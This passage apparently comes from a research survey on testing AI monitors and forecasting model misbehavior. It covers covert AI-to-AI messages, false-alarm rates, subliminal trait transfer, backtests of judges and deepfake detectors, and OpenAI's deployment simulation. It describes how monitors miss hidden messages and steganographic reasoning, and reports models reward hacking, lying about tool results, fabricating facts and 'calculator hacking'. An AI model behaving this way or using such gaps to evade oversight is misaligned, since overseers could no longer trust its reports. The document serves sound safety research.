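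They also checked that the measure does not count an open signal as a secret one. A model that summarized loan applications learned to use a negative tone for applicants of one nationality and a positive tone for those of another. The summaries influenced the loan predictions, but any capable reader could notice the tone. The sentinel predicted the decisions as accurately as the receiver did, so the measure showed no positive gap.

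The comparison works only if evaluators can show the same text to both readers in a safe setting and see its effect soon after. It also depends on the task. In one experiment, a disguise that changed words but not numbers barely affected a sentinel's ability to solve mathematics problems, but made it much harder to tell whether the writer had mentioned being in a test.

### When most alarms are false

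A monitor that looks for something rare can raise mostly false alarms. This problem often doesn't show up in planted tests, because they contain a much higher share of hidden messages than real traffic does. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of hidden messages and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, and one real message in 10,000 contains hidden text. In a million real messages, it would flag 95 of the 100 that contain hidden text and 9,999 of the 999,900 that don't. Only about 0.9% of its 10,094 alarms would be correct.

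| Share of messages with hidden text | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in a balanced test | 99% |
| 8% | 89% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

The 8% row uses the misconduct rate that *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misconduct, assumes for real use. The benchmark bases this rate on the share of user requests that are malicious, the closest available substitute for how often models misbehave. Nobody knows the corresponding rate for covert messages between AIs, and the table shows how much the results depend on it.

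In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked through the same problem for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small network that produces a million log entries a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise false alarms on only about one in 100,000 harmless entries if two thirds of its alarms were to be right. Axelsson expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore every alarm, even if they had time to investigate each one.

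In the example with one hidden message in 10,000, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would hardly change the share of correct alarms. Lowering the false alarm rate to about one in 10,000 would make half of the alarms correct. But evaluators would need about 30,000 clean samples to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, even if none of them triggered a false alarm.

A second monitor can help by checking only the messages that the first one flagged. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent, it flags about 90 of the 95 real messages and 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so nearly half of its alarms are correct. The improvement would be smaller if the two monitors made the same errors, as automated judges often do.

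### Codes that people thought of

A high detection rate shows that the monitor works on the planted codes, but a future AI could use others. Evaluators can partly measure this weakness by also testing the monitor on codes that weren't used to develop it. If it catches 95% of messages in familiar codes and 60% in the held-out ones, 60% is the better estimate for a new code, though it may still be too high for a code devised by an AI.

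The AI company Anthropic used known bad behavior in a similar way to test the system that monitors its models during training. According to its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the monitor examples of *reward hacks*, ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor detected about 90% of the hacks often enough to rate them a severe issue. It also reliably detected datasets that had caused broader misbehavior in earlier research. Some of the hacks it missed were of recognizable kinds, such as completing only the part of a task that would be graded. In a revised version of the report, Anthropic clarified that the test covered one key component of the monitoring, not the full system, so the 90% figure describes how well that component detects known behaviors.

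In another test in the report, Anthropic replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model solved them no less well. If the model had been relying on a private code in its choice of words, the rewording should have made its answers worse. This test is useful because it does not require guessing the code, so it can reveal codes that nobody planted. But Anwar and colleagues object that a code may survive paraphrasing, and that a paraphrase can also remove legitimate steps and so give the false impression of a code. Anthropic's result also covers only mathematics.

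Planting a secret can also make it unrealistically difficult for a model to hide. Evaluators typically use the model's instructions to tell it what to conceal. Anthropic notes that this may make the model more likely to reveal the secret than if it had, for example, a hidden goal of its own. A monitor could therefore perform better in such a test than against a model with its own reasons for secrecy.

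Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, found that current models readily learned to pass on a hidden message but had much more trouble reasoning step by step in hidden form. They often failed to learn hidden reasoning at all, though they succeeded when the visible task made hiding especially convenient. The researchers deliberately brought out these abilities, so their results don't show how often a model would use them unprompted. The results do suggest that evaluators should test for hidden messages and hidden reasoning separately, because a monitor's record on planted messages is weak evidence of how well it would catch hidden reasoning.

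### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, a channel that evaluators would not have thought to plant. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format. They then train a "student" model on the rest, without showing it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes says it is the cat. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), later research found that misaligned behavior can also pass from teacher to student this way.

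The teacher does not have to intend any message, and the student does not decode one. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains how the transfer can occur when both models start from the same weights θ₀. The teacher's weights are θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the change that gave it the preference, scaled to length 1, and ε is the size of that change. If training on the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights by δ, the student's squared distance from the teacher changes by

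‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ)

This is negative whenever δ is small enough and points partly in the direction of Δ. The student then moves closer to the teacher, and the part of its change that lies along Δ strengthens the preference for cats, even though the training data is only about numbers.

Cloud's team did not find the effect between models with different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later did, but with number data it was usually much weaker than between models with a shared origin. They compared students with control students that had trained on numbers from an unbiased model. In one family of small models, 97% of students that shared the teacher's origin were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median increase in probability among that 97% was 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and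 the order of the training data differed, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median increase of 0.8 percentage points among them. Sharing an origin gave no consistent advantage when students learned directly from the teacher's next-word probabilities.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small added set, and that it usually weakened or vanished when they changed the instructions at the start of the conversation. Tang and colleagues did observe it when training all the weights, so the small added set is not essential. But they did not study chat models, and their results do not show whether the effect depends on the instructions. They mostly used very small models and harmless preferences, so it is hard to judge how much the channel matters in commercial training.

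Even so, planted-message tests do not cover subliminal learning. A monitor looking for meaning in the numbers would find none. Comparing a receiver with a sentinel would not help either, because neither gains anything by reading the numbers, and the effect appears only after training on them.

The numbers can still carry a statistical trace. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, and 40% to 92% of the effect remained in one model family but only 5% to 36% in another. Earlier work on larger models had attributed the effect mainly to the order of the numbers. Evaluators with an unbiased copy of the teacher could compare the two models' numbers, but they could not tell from a difference which trait the data would pass on.

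A more direct check is to train one student on the suspect data and another on data from the unbiased copy, then compare their behavior. This requires an extra training run for every dataset, and the evaluators have to ask about the right trait. If they ask only about animals, they will miss a student that has learned to approve faulty code.

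## Retrospective tests against later generators

Evaluators can't list everything their planted messages and other stand-ins leave out, but once newer generators exist, they can use a backtest to measure how much an older stand-in missed.

### The procedure

Suppose that in January a company tests two code reviewers, A and B, on 1,000 faulty changes written by current models. A approves 10% of them and B approves 16%, and most of A's mistakes involve programs that do several things at once. The company records these results as its forecast for next year's models. It also saves the reviewers, their instructions, the programming tasks and the scoring rules, so that only the models writing the changes will differ. In December, it has the newest coding models write faulty changes for the same tasks and tests both reviewers again.

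If A now approves 19% and B 26%, the forecast ranked the two reviewers correctly but got their approval rates wrong. The company chose the better reviewer, but it needs more people to check A's work than it had planned. If most of A's new mistakes involve password checks, the stand-in also missed a kind of failure, which the company can add to the next one.

The company should decide in January how large an error would count against the stand-in. With 1,000 changes in each test, chance alone can make two measurements of a 10% rate differ by 2.6 percentage points. The number of later generators also matters, since a single one may be unusually easy or hard to predict.

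Waiting for new models gives a *true time split*, in which everything behind the forecast is older than the generators it predicts. Evaluators who want an answer sooner can choose a past cutoff date, use only what existed then, and predict models that have since appeared. The training data, the settings and the general-purpose model the target is built on all have to predate the cutoff. Evaluators also can't forget what they have learned since then. Someone who builds a "2023 stand-in" today knows that models which reason at length before answering came next, and may unintentionally include long chains of reasoning.

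A *simulated split* sorts generators by strength and treats the weak ones as old. It can be run without waiting for new generators, and it focuses on the effect of capability. But a weak model released this year may share training data and style with this year's strong models, so the real change over time could be larger than the difference between the two groups.

### Judges trained on weaker models' answers

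*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* uses a simulated split to study AI judges that pick the better of two responses. The researchers describe the judge's inputs with two separate distributions:

inputs = Q × R × R

Q is the distribution of questions, and R is the distribution of responses. R appears twice because the judge compares two responses. Separating Q from R lets researchers change R with a new generator, or Q with a new exam, while keeping the other fixed.

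Nine open models answered problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, 20 times each. Their *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt is correct, was between 0.17 and 0.26 for the four weak models and between 0.42 and 0.50 for the five strong ones. The groups only roughly follow release dates. Ministral 8B, a weak model, came out in October 2024, about a month after Qwen2.5 7B, a strong one.

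Each test item contained one correct and one incorrect response by the same model to the same question. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct response in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The researchers trained three open models as judges, on either weak or strong responses. The three training methods were copying GPT-4o's correct verdicts, learning to prefer its correct verdicts to its incorrect ones, and doing both.

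They then defined two measures, where J is the judge, its subscript shows which responses it trained on, and the subscript of Acc shows which responses it judged:

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

FutureProof is the forecast error from assuming that the old score will hold for new generators. RefreshAdvantage is the gain from retraining on the new generators' responses. The table shows accuracy on new questions for the judges trained with both methods and for the same models before training.

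| Responses in training | Responses judged | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Weak | 30.8% | 33.8% | 40.8% |
| None | Strong | 27.8% | 29.1% | 38.0% |
| Weak | Weak | 58.5% | 56.7% | 71.4% |
| Weak | Strong | 55.3% | 53.3% | 65.2% |
| Strong | Strong | 59.3% | 60.9% | 71.1% |
| Strong | Weak | 57.6% | 58.8% | 68.5% |

FutureProof was negative for all nine combinations of judge and training method, with losses of 0.9 to 6.2 points. RefreshAdvantage was always positive and reached 7.6 points for Ministral 8B.

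The untrained judges also did worse on the strong responses, losing an average of 3.5 points compared with 3.6 for the trained judges, so the losses alone don't show that the judges' training had gone out of date. Strong models' mistakes may be harder for any judge to see. However, the untrained judges were not far above guessing, so they had less accuracy to lose.

RefreshAdvantage is better evidence of aging, because both judges read the same responses and the difficulty cancels out. It averaged 4.1 points.

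Scores fell less under the reverse shift. Judges trained on strong responses scored an average of 1.6 points lower on weak ones, but this figure probably understates the effect of the shift, since weak responses were easier for untrained judges. A fairer comparison tests two judges on the same weak responses. Judges trained on strong responses scored an average of 1.1 points lower there than judges trained on weak ones, much less than their 4.1-point advantage on strong responses. A company that retrains its judge on new material can therefore expect its performance on old material to drop only a little.

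The old test predicted the judges' ranking much better than their scores. When the nine judges trained on weak responses are ranked by accuracy, only two neighboring pairs swap places between weak and strong responses, and another pair becomes tied. This fits the theoretical argument that predicting rankings requires fewer assumptions than predicting failure rates. But this ranking was easy to preserve because accuracy on strong responses ranged widely, from 34% to 65%. The Llama judges also saw a slightly different mix of responses, because no judge evaluated responses from its own base model.

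Both effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where the researchers tested only the two Mistral judges. The judges lost at most 1.8 points, and retraining improved them by at most 4.4. How quickly a judge becomes outdated therefore depends on the subject.

New questions could affect a judge's score more than new generators do. The Mistral Small judge trained on strong responses with both methods scored 81.3% on new responses to questions from its training data but 71.1% on responses to unfamiliar questions. This is another reason to keep the tasks fixed in a backtest.

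The researchers also gave the old judges some extra training on strong responses. For Mistral Small, this narrowed the accuracy gap between weak and strong responses from 3.2 points to 0.8, but accuracy on strong responses rose by only 0.7 points, while accuracy on weak ones fell by 1.7. The gap can therefore shrink mostly because a judge gets worse at weak responses, so evaluators should report both accuracies as well as the difference.

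### Deepfake detectors after eight months

Detectors of *deepfakes* (AI-made or AI-altered recordings of people) have the longest record of retrospective tests, because researchers have published dated collections of fakes since 2018. Each detector's score on fakes from its own time serves as a forecast of its score on later ones.

*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, Alan Turing Institute, 2025) used two versions of DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake webcam videos. The versions, from August 2024 and April 2025, show different people, and their fakes come from different software. The table gives *recall*, the share of fakes caught, and AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real video. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

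| Training videos | Test videos | AUROC | Fakes caught | Real videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2024 | 99.7% | 98.7% | 2.7% |
| 2024 | 2025 | 90.2% | 64.2% | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 2025 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| 2025 | 2024 | 94.5% | 97.8% | 24.2% |

Anyone relying on the 2024 test would have expected the detector to miss about one fake in 80, but it missed more than one in three.

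Some of this loss comes from a new kind of fake. About half of the 2025 fakes were *avatars*, videos made from a single picture, and the 2024 version contained none. The overall recall does not separate the loss due to avatars from the loss due to better versions of the older kinds of fake.

The AUROC fell much less than the recall. Many of the missed fakes still scored higher than most real videos, but below the alarm threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but the detector's owner would need some new fakes to know where to set it. A monitor's alarm threshold could likewise go out of date while the monitor still ranks messages fairly well by how suspicious they are.

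Ordinary inputs can change too. The 2025 detector caught nearly all the 2024 fakes but flagged 24% of the real 2024 videos. A backtest that includes only harmful material would miss this rise in false alarms.

Richings and colleagues also tested whether an old detector is a good starting point for a new one. It helped when they had new videos of only a few dozen people, but with about 100 people or more, starting from a general image model worked better. Earlier training can make a new kind of fake harder to learn. When they trained on half of the new collection, starting from the old detector instead of the general model lowered the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) for avatars from 81% to 62%.

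### Near chance in one study, over 90% in another

In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) found much worse results over a longer period. They updated small detectors on six collections of fakes from 2018 to 2024, one at a time in order of release, and tested them on later collections. They ran more than 600 simulations. For the main settings, the average AUROC was between 47% and 57%, which is close to guessing. The best result on the next collection was 59.4%.

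They summarized the decline with a formula:

AUROC after k steps = 0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54ᵏ

The 0.094 is the best margin over guessing on the next collection, and 0.54 is the average share of the margin that remained after one more step. At k = 3, the formula gives 0.515. The detectors' performance thus fell to chance level within about three steps, but even the best detector was only slightly better than chance after the first.

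Some of these detectors still did well on older fakes. The best one averaged 91.5% on collections it had already seen, but only 52.8% on later ones. Good results on every past generator may therefore be a poor guide to results on the next. Fontana and colleagues concluded that each generator leaves a signature that does not carry over to others.

That conclusion is too strong for images in general. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues, 2025) used the AI-GenBench benchmark, which orders 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date and divides them into groups of four. A detector is trained on the first group and tested on the second, then trained on the first two groups and tested on the third, and so on. This *sliding window* provides eight backtests instead of one.

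With the benchmark's standard training, four detectors averaged between 85% and 95% AUROC on the next group. Training on images compressed several times, as pictures on social media are, raised the overall average from 90.1% to 93.3%. However, the test images were compressed similarly, so part of the gain may come from matching the test conditions. Longer training raised the best detector's score to about 97%.

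The two studies differ mainly in what changed between steps. Fontana's collections move from faces altered in videos to whole pictures generated from text, and the real images change along with the fakes. AI-GenBench adds four image generators at a time to a growing and varied training set, so each new group is likely to resemble images the detector was already trained on. Fontana's detectors were also much smaller than most of those tested on AI-GenBench, but size can't explain the whole difference in results, because the lightest detector on AI-GenBench still scored 88.8%.

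An average over eight steps can hide one very bad step. Earlier work that inspired AI-GenBench found a significant drop in detector performance when the basic design of image generators changed. Evaluators should therefore report every step separately, since a bad step will affect a company that relies on the detector even if the average is good.

AI-GenBench also shows how hard it is to keep later information out of a backtest. Its detectors start from general image models, such as DINOv2 from 2023, that are newer than its first generators. Pellegrini and colleagues also compared dozens of settings by their performance on later generators. Choosing the best setting this way uses information that nobody would have had at the time, so its score is probably somewhat optimistic as a forecast for generators released after 2024.

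### When older training data works better

In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) found that older fakes can still be useful for training detectors, and that the newest training data is not always best. They trained detectors on a 2019 collection that used four methods of faking a face, then tested them on 14 collections from 2019 to 2025. The average AUROC was between 91% and 92%.

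In a separate experiment, Yermakov and colleagues compared detectors each trained on a single collection from 2019, 2021 or 2025. The detector trained on 2025 fakes did well on its own test but poorly on several older collections. The one trained on 2019 fakes matched or beat it on a wider range of collections, including many recent ones. They concluded that detection had not become steadily harder, and that training data should include both old and new methods.

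Detectors trained on the 2019 data still did worst on the 2025 version of DeepSpeak, with an AUROC of 78% to 79%, compared with 87% to 90% on the 2024 version. Their main training data included neither version, so the newer fakes seem to be harder to detect in general, not only for a detector trained on the 2024 version. Richings's detector, which was trained on the 2024 version, reached 90% on the 2025 one. The more recent data probably helped, although that detector also had a different design and had trained on the same style of webcam video.

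The study isn't a true forecast from 2019 either, because Yermakov and colleagues tuned the training on a validation set with videos from four later collections, including both versions of DeepSpeak. They kept the test videos separate, but someone working in 2019 would not have had any of this material.

The detectors also generalized better when the training data included the real video behind each fake. When the real and fake videos are unrelated, a detector can learn superficial differences such as the background. Evaluators who collect faulty code as stand-ins can do the same by including the correct version of each program, so that a reviewing model has to find the fault and can't rely on the topic or style.

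### Release date and training coverage

Newer generators can also appear easier to detect. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find the AI-written passages in texts that combine human and AI writing. One detector's F1 score was 0.11 higher for each year later that a generator was released. The increase for a second detector was smaller and could have been due to chance.

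The researchers attributed the rise to the training data. The oldest generators in the test were small open models that appeared rarely in that data, while the newer commercial models appeared often. The first detector's F1 score was 0.48 for small models and 0.83 for leading commercial ones. Isolating the effect of release date would require generators of similar size and openness from every period, which the collection did not have.

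The opposite confusion is possible in the DeepSpeak experiment. Only the newer fakes were missing from the training data, so an apparent effect of age may mostly be an effect of training coverage. Evaluators should therefore record when each generator appeared and how much of the training data resembles its output.

Tolstykh and colleagues also removed all of one developer's models from the training data and tested a detector on text from a model by that developer. In three such tests, the F1 score for AI-written text changed by about 0.01 at most. This is a weak substitute for a time split, because the training data still contained other models from the same period. One held-out model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is a modified version of a Qwen model, and other Qwen models stayed in the training data.

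### Text detectors and newer language models

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) came closer to a time split for text. Seven OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, each wrote 400 essays on two public questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Hao trained a separate detector for each model, using 300 of its essays and 100 by people. The detectors relied on how predictable each essay and its sentences were to GPT-2, a much older language model.

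Detectors trained on essays by any one of the five earlier models had AUROCs above 80% on essays by the other four, and many were above 90%. But they generally did poorly on essays by the two newest models in the study, o4-mini and GPT-5. Detectors trained on either of those two worked on the other but did poorly on the earlier models.

The break came between o3-mini and o4-mini, which OpenAI released less than three months apart. A trend fitted to the five earlier models would probably have predicted that o4-mini would be another easy case. How long a stand-in stays useful may therefore depend less on how much time passes than on whether developers change how they train their models.

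When Hao trained one detector on essays by all seven models, it identified each model's essays very well. The newer essays could still be distinguished from human ones, but the older detectors had learned the wrong signs. Richings and colleagues found the same with video, where a detector trained on the 2025 fakes caught 99% of them. Evaluators can interpret a failed backtest by retraining the target on a sample of the new content. If the score recovers, the target had been unprepared for that content. If it doesn't, the content may be beyond the target's ability, in which case more examples won't help.

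Hao's test was narrow because the training and test essays answered the same two questions and all the generators came from one company. Hao expects larger gaps between models from different developers.

Detectors can also fail for reasons unrelated to progress in AI. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built detectors from 30 measurable features of a text, such as its length, the variety of its vocabulary and how often it repeats phrases. Their F1 scores were 0.97 on one 2025 benchmark and 0.80 on another. The scores dropped considerably on other subjects and generators, and the features that mattered most differed greatly between the benchmarks. Much of the human writing in one benchmark was fiction, while the other drew on sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, so a detector could do well partly by recognizing where a text came from.

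This study's outside test collection dates from 2023, before the two benchmarks came out, so the study is not a forward time split. But its method could improve a backtest if evaluators recorded which features drive a detector's verdicts at the start, then looked for changes when new generators arrive. For example, if a code reviewer's alarms depended mostly on clumsy variable names, a company could expect trouble from models that choose better names, even before the alarms stopped.

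### From detectors and judges to benign behavior

All these studies measured whether a reader could distinguish real from fake or right from wrong. Someone who deploys an AI assistant also needs to know whether its behavior will stay benign when it reads content written by a stronger AI. For example, the assistant should ignore an instruction hidden in a report and refuse to help with a harmful plan, however well written the argument for it.

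The results for judges carry over best, because some bad behavior comes from a failure to understand. A reviewer may approve a hidden security hole because it can't follow the code. This is similar to missing an error in a mathematical solution, so a loss of several points on a stronger model's work is a reasonable first guess for such cases. The results are much weaker evidence about a target that understands the content and is persuaded by it.

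The 34-point drop in detector performance over eight months does not predict how well an assistant will behave when it reads text from later generators. A detector looks for traces of the generator, and better generators leave fewer of them. If AI writing became identical to human writing, no detector could work, but a reviewer could still check whether a program was correct. An assistant also does not need to know who wrote a report to ignore an instruction hidden in it.

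In another respect, the detector studies may be too optimistic, because nobody selected these fakes and essays to fool the detector being tested. For a backtest to cover content designed to fool its target, the later generators would need the same chance to optimize against that target as the earlier ones had.

Misbehavior is also rarer than the errors in these studies. If it rose from one case in 1,000 to three, evaluators would need about 8,000 tests with each generation's content to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Most of these experiments used a few hundred to a few thousand test items per condition, which was enough only because the differences were large.

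Scoring is also harder. The makers of a deepfake collection know which videos are fake, but someone has to decide whether an assistant's response was harmful. If an AI judge decides, it may be outdated too, and the measured rate of misbehavior might fall while the true rate rises. Evaluators can check for this by having people score a sample of responses from both the old and the new test.

Keeping the target the same is also difficult, because developers regularly update and retire commercial models. Evaluators would need either an open model or an agreement that keeps an old version available. They could take an open model from 2024, have generators from each later half-year write reports and arguments for the same tasks, and count how often the model misbehaves. The results would show how well the 2024 material had predicted the model's behavior on each later generation. The test would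 cover only tasks the evaluators had chosen, so they would have to compare the results with production traffic separately.

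## Forecasts checked against deployed systems

OpenAI has tried to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use, which its behavior on tasks chosen by evaluators doesn't show. It replayed real ChatGPT conversations with the new model before release, then checked the forecast against the model's own conversations afterward. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) calls this method *deployment simulation*. Unlike the backtests of judges and detectors, it covers everyday misbehavior, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool returned.

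### From old conversations to a forecast

Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that the researchers were not yet tracking.
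4. The researchers fix the list of misbehaviors and the instructions for an AI grader that looks for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

If the prefix that the researchers keep runs past a conversation's first message, it contains replies by the older model. These stand in for replies that the new model will write, because after release the new model will read its own earlier replies and users' responses to them. Some prefixes in the sample consist of a single opening message and contain no model-written text.

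Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Their main test was a forecast for GPT-5.4 based on GPT-5.2's conversations, and the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

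### Predicting the direction of change

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing set of challenging prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

Three of the prompts' six errors concerned extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so they could not predict the direction of change. This is a weakness of the prompts, but without those cases the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the prompts 7 times. Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times.

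Challenging prompts can also misrepresent how common a misbehavior is. GPT-5.4 failed 0.0% of the prompts about non-violent crime, which gave a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was 1.5-fold.

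The high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because some misbehaviors are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and any sensible forecast would get that difference roughly right. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's rates correlate with the real ones at about 0.88, while using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

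The researchers' own test led to a similar conclusion. The simulation was closer than the assumption of unchanged rates for 11 of the 20 misbehaviors, but it was no better on average (p = 0.66). These examples show why:

| Misbehavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
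| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they increased. The worst error was on *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. The forecast was 21 times too low, whereas assuming the old rate would continue would have given a figure about three times too low.

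The simulation was more accurate than assuming unchanged rates for 8 of the 11 misbehaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. However, singling out the large changes favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change has to be wrong for them. Developers also can't know before release which misbehaviors will change this much. They can still treat a large predicted increase as a reason to investigate, but the calculator hacking error shows that a predicted decrease is not a good reason to stop looking.

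The researchers first registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but they had not yet looked at the results. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the challenging prompts or the assumption of unchanged rates. The April forecasts clearly beat the prompts (p = 0.006), but correcting a mistake in that comparison weakened the result (p = 0.047). Because the researchers made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they don't count the corrected result as confirmation.

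The audit for new misbehavior has a more encouraging but short record. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of the simulated replies would have revealed it before release. Conversations from GPT-5 were enough to elicit the behavior in the new model.

### Old prefixes or an unfaithful environment

A forecast can be wrong because the old prefixes differ from the new ones, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment. They write r(X→Y) for the misbehavior rate when model X answers prefixes from model Y's deployment, and r(X) for the real rate when X is in use. Then

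r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the total error. The *prefix error* is r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4), in which only the source of the prefixes changes. The *environment error* is r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4), in which only the environment changes.

The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose GPT-5.4 misbehaves 12 times per 100,000 replies when tested on old prefixes, 6 times when tested on its own prefixes, and 10 times in real use. The old prefixes double the measured rate, and the test environment multiplies it by 0.6, so the forecast is only 1.2 times the real rate.

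For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the real product, which they have since fixed. Tools remain a difficulty because a web search or a file may return something different the next time.

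This supports using stand-ins, since replacing the new model's conversations with its predecessor's added relatively little error. However, the prefix error reflects changes in both the model's earlier turns and what users asked, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a different writer. Misbehavior rates also varied within a single model's deployment, often more than between neighboring models. The researchers conclude that the most recent conversations may make better prefixes, although OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions could explain some of the variation.

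### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result can depend on files or services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model write the tools' responses. This adds another stand-in to the test, because the agent reads a model's imitation of the tools' output.

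The method was tested on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees who used Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the tool simulator had the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

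There is some evidence that such forecasts work for agents. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that a simulation predicted more severe misbehavior from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and that monitoring of employees' real use showed an increase of similar size. But some of the prefixes came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test did not rely only on old inputs. OpenAI also could not fairly check its earlier ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much.

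### Public conversations from 2023 and 2024

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether such researchers could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Five newer OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations.

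The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent conversations. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate when the model was tested on WildChat conversations, even though they were more than a year older than the model.

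The forecasts were much worse for misbehavior in agentic work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these six categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. Yet the average error across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, was only 3.6-fold, so the two figures must come from different ways of averaging. This makes it hard to say how much worse the agentic forecasts were.

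About 67% of conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such short conversations contain little model-written text, so WildChat is better evidence that old human requests remain useful than that old AI replies do.

Sheahan and Carroll also had an OpenAI model judge replies from several companies' models. The resulting ranking of 11 models agreed on 53 of 55 pairs with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to test for serious misbehavior, even though the two sets of stand-ins were very different. But both rankings may mostly reflect the models' ordinary quality, and an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Using a different OpenAI judge hardly changed the ranking, but the two judges could share that bias.

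### How often models recognized the test

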